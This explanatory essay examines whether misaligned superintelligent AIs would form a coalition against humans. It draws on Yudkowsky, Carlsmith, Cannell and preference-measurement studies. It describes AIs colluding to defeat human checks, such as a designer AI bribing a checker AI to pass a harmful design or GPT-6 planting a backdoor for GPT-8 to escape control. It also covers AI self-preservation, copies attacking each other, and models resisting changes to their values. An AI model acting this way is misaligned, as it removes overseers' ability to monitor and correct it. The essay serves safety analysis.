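# Would superintelligent AIs with different values side with one another against humans?

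## The question and the argument for an AI coalition

Suppose twenty superintelligent AI systems exist at once. Their values differ, none of them cares about human welfare, and humans are still alive and control some of the things the AIs want. The AIs might act as a bloc against humans, they might fight one another, or some might side with humans against the rest. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, disagree about which to expect. Much of the disagreement concerns a short passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will kill everyone. The example of twenty superintelligences comes from item 34, where Yudkowsky predicts that they would cooperate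 with each other and leave humanity out.

The answer matters because some people hope that having many AIs will keep humans safe. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes one version of this hope, from the book *Gaming the Future* by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with emerging technology. The institute expects that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor points out that those checks depend on politicians having a limited ability to collude, and that AIs will probably have better tools for cooperation. The AIs could also check each other perfectly well and still be an unchecked government from humans' point of view, just as chimpanzees gain little from a better balance of power among humans.

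If the AIs fought each other instead of uniting against humans, humans might be able to bargain, but the fighting would also be dangerous. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considers a catastrophic failure of bargaining between AI systems an existential risk in itself, and argues that giving each system the right values does not sufficiently address it.

### Terms

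A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Its final values are the things it wants for their own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI would also want to have electricity and working sensors, and to stay switched on until it finished. These are instrumental goals, because it would want them only as means to the count.

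A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences over gambles. If an AI's utility function gives 1 to a universe full of paperclips, 0.5 to a half-full universe and 0 to a universe with none, the AI is indifferent between having half the universe for certain and tossing a fair coin for all of it. Arguments about AI coalitions rely heavily on utility functions, but these are an idealisation, and Bayesian Investor doubts that an explicit utility function would fully describe an AGI's values.

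An AI is misaligned if its final values differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. It is partly aligned if it gives human welfare some weight among other things it values. The twenty AIs in the opening case give human welfare no weight. A multipolar outcome is a future in which several powerful AIs exist and none dominates the rest. The opposite is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single agent with no significant rival.

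The opening case relies on two theses from Bostrom's paper. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could care only about sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One can therefore predict some of what a superintelligence would do while knowing almost nothing about its final goals.

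Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the convergence thesis settles who sides with whom. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, so it allows twenty superintelligences to have unrelated goals or all to have the same one. Bostrom's convergence argument about the drive for unlimited resources mainly concerns a singleton, and he warns that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates matters in ways nobody yet fully understands.

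### What would make a coalition natural

A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate their actions and share what they gain. A coalition of AIs is natural if the AIs' values or situation would produce it without anyone arranging it. This can mean at least four things.

The AIs might want the same things, or they might only need the same things. Two AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible, and do not mind who makes them, have little to disagree about except method. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have different goals, but both need steel and electricity. They have a reason to cooperate if someone else is keeping steel from both of them, and a reason to fight if there is too little for both. A shared need is therefore weak grounds for predicting an alliance without knowing more about the situation.

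The AIs might instead be able to strike deals with one another. Agents with nothing in common can cooperate if each can rely on the other to do its part, just as two firms whose owners detest each other can both profit from a contract. Or the AIs might feel some kinship as fellow machines. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this. We might expect in-group loyalty in an intelligent social species that evolved, but an artificial mind need not have any. Machine solidarity remains possible, but anyone who predicts it has to explain where it would come from.

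Yudkowsky's argument is about deals between AIs. Item 34 assumes that the twenty superintelligences have different utility functions, so evidence that AIs would want different things doesn't count against it. A different argument is that all AIs will end up with the same values, and evidence that AIs are bad at bargaining doesn't count against that one. People who debate "natural" alliances can therefore be arguing about different claims without noticing.

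A coalition also differs from a single agent in that its members keep their own values, and each has a reason to stay only as long as staying is better than leaving. Item 35 of *AGI Ruin* blurs this distinction by claiming that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one agent. The distinction may not matter much to humans facing the coalition, but it matters a good deal for whether the coalition lasts.

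Software can copy itself exactly, and Bostrom suggests that it may make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies. A thousand copies of the sand counter are one party if they all want the same count finished. The "twenty superintelligences" therefore have to be twenty sets of values, however many machines there are.

A coalition of convenience is held together only by a present common interest and is liable to split when that interest ends. If the AIs' common interest were getting rid of humans, the split would come too late to help humans.

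### Four premises

In item 34, Yudkowsky calls cooperation among the superintelligences, without humanity, the "natural and obvious equilibrium". An equilibrium is a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. He argues that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for example because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

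Item 35 concerns the plan of playing AIs off against each other. Humans ask one AI to design a nanosystem (molecular-scale machinery) and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Even if the designer cannot work out what the checker wants, it can commit to giving half the universe to whatever agent checks its designs, if the designs are approved. A checker that can verify this commitment then has a reason to approve a design it should have reported. Human-level intelligences could not make this bargain because they could not verify the commitment. Yudkowsky adds a cruder version for anyone who finds such commitments far-fetched. The designer hides in its design the code of a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between designer and checker, and a superhuman checker can see that it will.

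Neither item lists its premises, and the last premise below is only implicit in both. The argument runs roughly as follows.

Premise 1: Each AI gets more of what it wants if the AIs cooperate with one another than if they do not.

Premise 2: The AIs can secure that cooperation, so that each can count on the others to keep their part.

Premise 3: Humans cannot join the agreement.

Premise 4: Humans are worth less to the AIs as allies than they would cost.

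Conclusion: The AIs will cooperate with one another and not with humans.

Premise 1 is easy to grant for the designer and the checker. For example, if the whole universe is worth 1 to each AI, and a checker that reports the designer keeps working under human supervision with a 2 per cent chance of one day getting everything, then reporting is worth 0.02 to the checker and the bargain is worth 0.5. The exact figures hardly matter. The premise would fail for two AIs with exactly opposed values, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other and they would have nothing to divide.

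Premise 2 is more open to doubt. Yudkowsky has in mind AIs that reason about each other's code. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, thinks this is unlikely to matter for early cooperation between AIs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that the systems will probably be messy and will have to judge one another by their behaviour, as people do. Bayesian Investor also expects a delay, because evolution selected humans heavily for modelling other humans, while developers will probably put less weight on that skill in AIs. But Bayesian Investor cannot say how long the delay would be or what humans could do with it.

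Christiano also objects that even if the AIs had every incentive to collude, developers would not need to rely on a checker's incentives if they could use training to search for a system that does in fact raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He acknowledges that he may be misreading item 35. If he is right, premises 1 and 2 could both hold and this checker might still report the designer.

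The case for premise 3 depends on premise 4. *AGI Ruin* says humans would be excluded because they lack the ability to take part. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, an essay that defends the same conclusion, agrees that humans could not join the negotiations unaided, because they could not tell from an agent's code whether it had the values it was supposed to have. But any one of the superintelligences could make it possible for humans to join by giving them a way to check. (It could also give them a fake one, and humans might not know the difference.) So humans are excluded partly because no AI wants to include them. According to the essay, this is because every extra signatory is one more party to share the cosmos with, and none of the AIs cares about humans for their own sake.

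The strength of this reason depends on what humans can contribute. Suppose the twenty AIs split everything equally, so that each gets 5 per cent. If humans join as a twenty-first equal party, each gets about 4.76 per cent. Each AI then does better by admitting humans if this raises the chance that the arrangement succeeds by more than a twentieth of its original value, for instance from 90 per cent to 95 per cent. If humans accepted a smaller share, a smaller increase would be enough. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about how much humans can still help or hinder the AIs, and it could be false at one date and true a few years later.

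The *common sense case* uses a story to argue that the strong may leave out even a useful ally. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Hints of the plan come out as they haggle, the intended victims grow suspicious, and the offer loses value until the rival nation makes a counter-offer that the tribe cannot match. The tribe loses mainly because it is at fewer of the meetings, and nobody in the story needs to read anyone else's code. The story makes the conclusion easier to picture but is not much evidence for it, because the feature that decides the outcome was built into the story, and the essay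 mentions real oligarchs and rival colonisers only in passing.

Jacob Cannell, who expects advanced AI to resemble the brain, disputed this whole argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky and others in 2022. In his simple model, two AIs and humanity each want to remake the universe in their own way. A staple maximiser is as much a rival to a paperclip maximiser as it is to humanity. Two of the three pairs include humans, and nothing in the model makes the two AIs more likely to form a coalition than either of the other pairs. Cannell wrote that to get a natural coalition of AIs against humans, one has to add further "postulated speculative differences" that set AIs apart from us.

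Cannell is right that the coalition does not follow from a difference in values alone. The argument also needs premises 2 to 4: the AIs can make binding agreements, humans cannot join them, and humans have too little to offer. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these premises are not speculative, because they follow from the AIs being superintelligent. Cannell partly conceded this, writing that if the AIs really were so much better than humans at modelling one another, humans would probably have no relevant power left and would not count as coalition partners anyway. The narrower dispute that remains is whether there will be a period in which AIs can already make bargains that exclude humans while humans still hold enough to be worth bargaining with, and what the AIs would do in that period.

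## Whether AIs that do not value humans have anything else in common

By stipulation, none of the twenty AIs in the opening case gives any weight to human welfare. They may have nothing else in common, because those who lack the same thing can differ in every other way. Non-smokers, for example, vote for every party and follow every religion.

Non-smokers did come together on one issue, though. Many of them wanted smoke-free trains and restaurants because other people's smoke bothered them, and in many countries they got what they wanted. So a group defined only by what its members lack can still act together if other people do something that affects them all, but this won't make them agree about anything else. The AIs might all want humans to stop switching AIs off, whatever their final values were.

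### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in 1984. According to *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), this space contains the animal minds on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many minds.

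Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs are not a natural class. Humans are one, because they all have the same brain architecture, and they fill a tiny dot on his map of possible minds. "AI" could refer to almost anything outside that dot. He also argued that roughly two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. "All superintelligences that do not value humans would side with one another" is a claim about all minds of a certain kind, so his own argument applies to it. He accepted this in a 2022 exchange with Cannell and others, granting that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would defect against the rest.

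Counting possible minds doesn't tell us how alike two actual AIs would be. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and petunias both rely on a molecular machine called ATP synthase, while two AI designs might not have even that much in common. Phil Goetz, a commenter, objected that common parts do not make two things similar. Every English document contains the word "the", but *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu are less alike than an English novel and a Russian one. The objection matters because two AIs with entirely different machinery could want the same thing, and a coalition based on common values depends on what the AIs want.

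"Drawing" an AI's values from the space of possible minds means picking them at random, which requires a probability for each possible set of values. There is no obvious way to assign these probabilities. One common proposal is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to values with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The choice of language can therefore make the probability of a catastrophic set of values as large or as small as one likes, as Cymbalista, Harwood, Faustino and a co-author point out in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a research post from the group Dovetail Research.

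Developers train AIs on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, so the AIs they build are not random draws from the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2022, when he said that this space is very wide but that which parts of it current training methods can reach is a harder question. A random draw is still a useful baseline, because it shows what "the AIs have different values" would mean if nothing connected them.

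### Values as directions

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. Suppose we can describe any state of the world by d features, such as the number of paperclips or the amount of pleasure. An agent's values are then a list of d weights, one for each feature, which we can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Doubling all the weights would not change what the agent prefers, so only the arrow's direction matters, and we can give every arrow a length of 1.

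The cosine similarity of two arrows measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If two directions are picked at random, their similarity is 0 on average, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. To find how far it usually is from 0, we can rotate the space so that the first arrow lies along the first axis. The similarity is then the first coordinate of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate tends to be larger than another, so each square is 1/d on average. The standard deviation of the similarity is therefore 1/√d. With three features this is about 0.58, so random arrows are often quite similar or quite opposed. With 1,000 features it is about 0.03, so nearly every pair is close to perpendicular.

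Human values are one more arrow in this space, so two AIs with random values are about as far from each other as either is from humans. If there are twenty such AIs, their arrows and humanity's are all at nearly right angles to one another, so the AIs do not form a cluster that excludes humans.

Assuming that none of the AIs values humans barely changes how similar their values are. If human welfare is one of the 1,000 features and all twenty AIs give it a weight of zero, their other 999 weights are still random. The average similarity between two AIs stays at 0, and the standard deviation rises from 0.03162 to 0.03164.

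If the values of a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are perpendicular, a new paperclip is, in itself, neither good nor bad for the staple maximiser. The two may well fight over steel, but only as a means to their separate ends. When values are represented by 1,000 random weights, two AIs almost never have exactly opposed values, so they can nearly always gain something by cooperating. But the same is true of an AI and humans, so if AIs' values really were random, they would give an AI no more reason to make a deal with another AI than with humans.

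### What shared training changes

Two AIs that learned from much the same data might have something in common that random AIs lack. Suppose each AI's arrow is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part comes from training and is the same for both AIs. The other is private to each AI, and is perpendicular to the other AI's private part and to human values. If c is the direction of the common part and u is the direction of the private part, the AI's arrow is √r·c + √(1−r)·u, where r is a number between 0 and 1. (The square roots keep the length at 1.)

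The similarity between the two AIs is then r, because only the common parts overlap. If k is the similarity between human values and the common part, each AI's similarity to humans is k√r. The AIs are more similar to each other than to humans only if r is greater than k√r, that is, if k is less than √r.

| r | k | Similarity between the AIs | Similarity of each AI to humans | Each AI is closer to |
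|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | humans |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.21 | the other AI |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the other AI |

The first row may look odd, since its two AIs had the same training but each resembles humans more than it resembles the other. Similarly, if you aim two darts at a bullseye and each misses at random, they will usually land further from each other than from the bullseye, because each has its own error. But if a steady wind blows both to the left, they may land close together and away from the bullseye.

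The scatter of the darts represents the parts of each AI's values that are unique to it, and the wind represents the gap between the values training instils and human values. In the third row the gap is as small as in the first, but there is much less scatter, so the AIs end up closer to each other than to humans. A small error shared by every AI can therefore separate AIs as a group from humans more than large errors that differ from one AI to the next. We can't work out from this model how large r and k are for real systems, and researchers have only begun to measure the values of real AIs.

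An AI with a similarity of 0.64 to humans can still be one of the twenty that do not value humans, because human values include a lot besides human welfare. Yudkowsky, in *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities, and suggests that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. An AI could be easily bored, and could want the universe to be full of conscious beings, without caring about any human alive today. Suppose human welfare has a weight of 0.6 in the model's human arrow. An AI that gives it no weight can still have a similarity of up to 0.8 to human values as a whole, because the other human weights have a combined length of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

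That similarity would be little comfort to living humans, but it means that "does not value humans" covers both AIs that resemble us a good deal and AIs that don't resemble us at all. If training gave the AIs common values unrelated to human ones, k would be 0 and the AIs would be closer to each other than to humans, however small r was. This is the best case for a coalition based on common values, but it requires a reason to think that AI training would repeatedly produce the same strange values.

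### Small differences and strong optimisation

In the model of arrows, if an AI's values have a similarity of 0.9 to human values and it pushes the world as far as it can in its own favourite direction, humans get 90 per cent of what an equally strong push in their direction would have given them. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, thinks real values do not work like this. He holds that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. For example, an AI might have every human value except the dislike of repetition, and fill the universe with one excellent experience repeated over and over.

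The usual explanation is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two agents may rank ordinary outcomes in almost the same way. But a powerful optimiser searches far beyond ordinary outcomes for the one it ranks highest, and the two agents may disagree completely about that one.

Cymbalista and colleagues give an example with two trains approaching a junction. Humans score the outcome where both trains go straight on 0.9, the two outcomes where only one turns 0.7 and 0.4, and the outcome where both turn and crash 0. An AI that controls the switches gives the same scores, except that it scores the crash 1. It agrees with humans about three of the four outcomes, but it will crash the trains because it scores that outcome highest.

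To illustrate with a larger example, suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and humans give them evenly spaced scores from 0 to 0.999. An AI gives the same scores, except that it gives 1 to the outcome humans consider worst. The correlation between their scores (the cosine similarity after subtracting the average from each set) is about 0.994. If the AI picked an outcome at random from the top half of its ranking, the human score would average about 0.75, almost exactly the same as for a random pick from the top half of the humans' ranking. If the AI picked its favourite outcome, the human score would be 0.

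Cymbalista and colleagues prove several results of this kind. In one setting, outcomes vary continuously, and developers can check that an AI's values rarely differ from human values by more than some small amount. However strict the check, some catastrophic set of values will pass it, because an AI's values can match human values almost everywhere but have a very narrow spike at the worst possible outcome. When there are finitely many outcomes, a strict enough check can rule out full catastrophe.

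Another result concerns agents that want the same things but in different proportions. Suppose a restaurant's owner and its AI manager both want to serve more meals and satisfy more customers. Their budget is limited, so at some point more of one means less of the other. If the AI cares enough about the number of meals, it will serve as many as it can and give up on satisfaction altogether. The harm to the owner depends on how bad the worst available trade-off is. If every efficient way to spend the budget leaves customers fairly happy, the disagreement does little harm.

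These results show what can happen, but not how likely it is. Cymbalista and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the values with the narrow spike aren't particularly natural. So the results support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Values very close to human values can lead to disaster under strong optimisation, but nobody has shown that they usually would.

If value is fragile, so that near misses are worthless, then nearly identical values would probably not give two AIs a reason to side together. Suppose a similarity of 0.9 between an AI's values and human values is not enough to make the AI's ideal universe worth anything to humans. Then the same similarity between two AIs is probably not enough to make one's ideal universe worth anything to the other. Their values would have to be the same in every way that matters, or they would need some other reason to cooperate, such as a deal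 in which each gets part of the universe to use as it likes.

### Whether "the AIs" are one group

The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI risk of "othering" the AIs. He thinks they are reacting to the prospect of powerful and very different AIs with a general fear of difference, and he has written that "'Hate' and 'intolerance' aren't overly strong terms for this attitude". Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument. In this reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations, so he concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

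Hanson's denial has two parts. He expects AIs to be more like us than the worriers think, because developers will design them to fit into roles that humans now fill, and because law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. He also expects future humans to be less like us than the worriers think. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, in Hanson's view mostly because of competition and economic change rather than careful reflection. Even without AI, our distant descendants might have values that would appal us.

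Carlsmith rejects much of this. He points out that Yudkowsky and others are willing to care about the welfare of AIs and do not mind that AIs are made of silicon. Some differences are also worth fearing. If Bob likes murder and you don't, it is reasonable to be afraid when Bob becomes powerful. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will be trained for human jobs to the claim that they will have human-like values. I think Carlsmith is right on this last point, because a person can learn to do a job well while caring about something else entirely.

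Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Hanson has identified a real problem. If future humans' values would drift until they horrified us, then whatever justifies controlling the values of AIs seems to justify controlling our descendants' values too, and many people are uncomfortable with that. Hanson adds that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith replies that almost any agent is glad nobody replaced it with one that has different values, so our being glad proves little. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they didn't fix our values.

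In the next essay of the same series, Carlsmith applies the argument from fragile value to humans. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness, and negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering. The two groups have similar brains and often similar friends, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could split into factions over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If any small difference in values is enough to ruin a future, each of us is surrounded by people whose ideal futures are worthless to us, and the division between humans and AIs is only one of billions.

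Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would, and he cites an observation by Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference. But he also notes that nobody has shown that human values would converge with enough reflection. The same point applies to AIs, because a reason to expect small differences in values to divide AIs from humans is also a reason to expect them to divide AIs from one another, unless something makes the AIs' values more uniform than ours.

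In a comment on Carlsmith's first essay, Matthew Barnett argues that it leaves out part of Hanson's criticism. He reads Hanson as also objecting to the assumption that AIs would act as a united group. Barnett compares AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but who don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from becoming one. He criticizes Ajeya Cotra's story of an AI takeover for using the name "Alex" both for one copy of a model and for all the copies together. If the copies are not a unit, plotting together is risky because each new AI that learns of the plan might expose it. And an AI that humans have trained to catch deception in other AIs has no particular reason to join the deceivers.

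Barnett is right that being an AI does not by itself give a system a reason to side with other AIs. His comparison with smart people is a weaker argument against AIs making deals with one another. Smart people can't inspect one another's brains to check who will keep a promise, and they have friends and relatives who are not especially smart. The superintelligences Yudkowsky describes would have no such ties to humans, and he expects them to be able to check whether others will keep a promise. Another commenter, Nick K., replied to Barnett that even if AIs did not form a natural coalition, the result could look much the same to humans.

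Even copies of one model are a single party only if they want the same thing. If a thousand copies each want power for themselves, they have a thousand different goals despite sharing the same source code. Carlsmith makes this point about human egoists. If Bob and Sally each want things for themselves, their similarity sets them against each other.

Similar values are a poor guide to who will side with whom. Two collectors with identical taste will bid against each other for the same painting, while a collector who likes only paintings and one who likes only stamps can easily divide the contents of a house. In the 2022 exchange, Cannell cited the Second World War, with democracies on one side and autocracies on the other, as an example of countries with similar values siding together. But the Soviet Union fought alongside the democracies for most of the war, because Germany had invaded it.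 Yudkowsky's prediction rests on the AIs making deals, which does not require similar values.

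## Whether AIs trained in similar ways end up with similar values

Two AIs that want the same state of the world don't need to make a deal, because each already has a reason to help the other succeed. If AIs tend to acquire the same values, a coalition could form without the bargaining in Yudkowsky's argument. There is some reason to expect shared values, because a few companies build the most capable AIs, using similar methods and training them on much of the same text. How much two AIs have in common depends on how they are related.

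### From copies to competitors' models

The leading AIs today are large language models (LLMs), programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first pre-train a model, setting its weights by training it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Then they fine-tune it, adjusting the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A model's values must come from its weights or from the text it receives while running, such as its instructions and any notes it kept from earlier sessions.

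Copies of one model have identical weights, so they can differ only in what they read and do once they are running, though those differences can be large. One copy may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and if they keep notes, they will build up different memories. Copies with opposing instructions could still have the same final values, just as lawyers on opposite sides of a case can have the same politics. But if developers let each copy keep learning from its own work, the weights would start to differ too.

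A developer can train a new version of a model starting from the old version's weights or from scratch. Either way, the developer usually reuses much of the data and many of the methods, and may use the old version to write or grade training examples for the new one. But developers often change the fine-tuning because they disliked something about the old version.

A developer may also sell a general assistant and a programming model at the same time. If it fine-tuned both from the same pre-trained model, they started with the same weights. The company probably also has one set of rules for how all its models should behave. But it rewarded the two models for different things, and a model fine-tuned mostly to pass software tests may have picked up habits that the assistant didn't.

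Models from different developers don't share weights, but they are trained on many of the same websites and books. Developers also train models on the output of other models. Some do this deliberately because it is a cheap way to copy abilities, and others do it unintentionally because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. A model can therefore pick up quirks from another company's model. The models differ because each company has its own private data and rules, and the people it pays to rate answers have their own tastes.

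### "Similar values by default"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He imagines two models that didn't yet exist, GPT-6 and GPT-8. GPT-6 has a chance to hide a backdoor in some code, and GPT-8 could later use that backdoor to escape human control. GPT-6 can't influence what GPT-8 will want. But suppose GPT-6 cares about some data structure X, and expects GPT-8 to care about X too because their designs and training data are so similar. Then GPT-6 has a reason to plant the backdoor even though GPT-8 has promised it nothing.

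According to Carlsmith, AIs with different values could still side with one another if their values are much closer to each other's than to human values. GPT-6 would then prefer a future run by GPT-8 to one run by humans. He expects GPT-6's values to be much more like those of GPT-8, or of a model that another company trained in a similar way, than like those of a given human. He also thinks that different fine-tunings of one model might have much in common. But he notes that different kinds of training may shape AIs' motivations so strongly that they diverge more than we are used to seeing among humans. He gives each side only a sentence or two and doesn't say which effect is larger.

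GPT-6's preference for GPT-8 over humans might also be too weak to matter. Suppose that GPT-6 values a future under its own control at 1, one under GPT-8 at 0.05 and one under humans at 0.01. If the backdoor gives GPT-8 a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and humans stay in control otherwise, planting it is worth 0.03 to GPT-6. GPT-6 would do better to report the opportunity if humans offered it enough in return to make a human-run future worth more than 0.03. If GPT-8 had the same values as GPT-6, planting the backdoor would be worth about 0.5, and humans would have to offer far more.

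Carlsmith raises the possibility that most AIs develop an interest in X early in training, but keep it only if they then start performing well in order to protect it. In the others, further training replaces X with something else, such as a desire for reward. If so, GPT-6 could not count on GPT-8 to care about X just because the two were trained in similar ways.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also worry about AIs with a common origin. They call collusion between several instances of one superintelligence, or between a superintelligence and improved versions of itself, a "particularly important" case. They think this may happen naturally, and is likely if the instances are built with the same goals. They also expect AIs with different goals to collude whenever this helps both at humans' expense, so they do not quite claim that copies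 are the most likely AIs to collude.

### Copies that want different things

Copies that have to share a limited resource are rivals if each wants something for itself, like the thousand copies that each want power, but not if they all want the same state of the world.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and does not mind who makes them. Two copies, A and B, have 100 tonnes of steel between them. A's factory makes 10,000 paperclips per tonne and B's makes 12,000. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.) Splitting the steel equally would produce 1.1 million paperclips, while giving it all to B would produce 1.2 million. A therefore prefers to give B all the steel, and would even agree to be switched off if that freed enough electricity for a few more paperclips. The copies could still disagree about facts, such as which factory is better, but neither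 has a reason to lie to the other, so they can settle it by comparing records.

Suppose two copies of an AI each want to keep themselves running for as long as possible. Their servers can provide 100 years of running time in total, so an equal split gives each copy 50. Whichever copy attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of deleting the other and getting all 100 years, and a 40 per cent chance of being deleted. Attacking first therefore gives a copy 60 years on average, compared with 50 from an equal split. If the copies care only about their own expected running time, each has a reason to attack the other.

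These two copies may still work together against humans. If they could jointly seize a data centre good for another 300 years, an equal split would give each of them 200. But, much like the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser, they would need an agreement, and each would have to worry about whether the other would keep it. Their identical weights give them no common purpose, although they may make it easier for each to predict what the other will do.

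Whether AIs share goals depends partly on what each one counts as itself. If two copies both want to survive, and each takes "I" to mean everything that runs on their shared weights, they want the same thing. Carlsmith also considers an AI that extends "I" to later versions with different goals. It likes paperclips, but it would help a successor that likes staples, because it regards the successor as itself. People do something similar when they save for an old age in which they expect to have different tastes. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might learn to identify with later versions if developers train it to keep pursuing objectives while its weights are changing. He also imagines AIs that are loyal to AIs as a group and want AIs to take over, whatever those AIs then do.

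Either kind of loyalty would make a coalition much easier to form. But Carlsmith asks why anyone should expect AIs to have such specific goals, since loyalty, unlike power, is not useful for most other goals. The preferences of existing models are one place to look for signs of such loyalty.

### Measuring what models prefer

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 LLMs pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented the pairs in both orders and repeated the questions, because models do not always give the same answer.

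They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because an LLM's answers vary. The probability that the LLM prefers x to y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)), where Φ converts the number in the brackets into a probability. For example, if μ(x) is 1, μ(y) is 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the number in the brackets is about 1.41 and the LLM should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

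An LLM's preferences are coherent if a single set of utilities predicts its choices well, including choices that nobody used to calculate the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. They also measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest LLMs had one less than 1 per cent of the time.

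Mazeika and colleagues compared different models' values by treating each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair of lists. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different model families. The researchers suspect this is because the models' pre-training data overlaps.

This is the best-known evidence that AIs' values converge, but there are at least two reasons to be careful with it. Weaker models give noisier answers, and noise makes any two models' answers look less alike. Some of the increase in similarity may therefore come from better models answering more consistently, even if their underlying preferences were always similar. The outcomes also include many that almost everyone ranks the same way, such as saving a life over being in debt. Two models could score as similar by agreeing on these while disagreeing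 about everything controversial.

A coalition of AIs against humans requires the AIs' values to be closer to each other's than to humans', so we also need to know how similar the models are to people. Mazeika and colleagues compared the two using 150 proposals for US policy. The LLMs were tightly clustered on the political left, while more than 30 politicians and party averages were spread more widely. But the politicians' answers were guesses by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, rather than their own.

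Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate "exchange rates", or how much of one thing a model would give up for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. This looks like the beginnings of loyalty among AIs, although GPT-4o also ranked some humans far above others, so it was not simply dividing the world into AIs and people.

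The other results are mixed. Models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power through physical force, with some exceptions. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, especially changes that reversed a strong preference. A model that opposed such changes would also have some reason to object to a successor with different values, which makes an alliance between successive versions less likely unless developers preserve the values that matter to the model.

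### How much depends on the question

GPT-4o's unequal treatment of human lives may reflect how the question is asked more than GPT-4o's values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It preferred some countries to others when they gave it four answers, each favouring one of the two countries, but when they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that for every pair.

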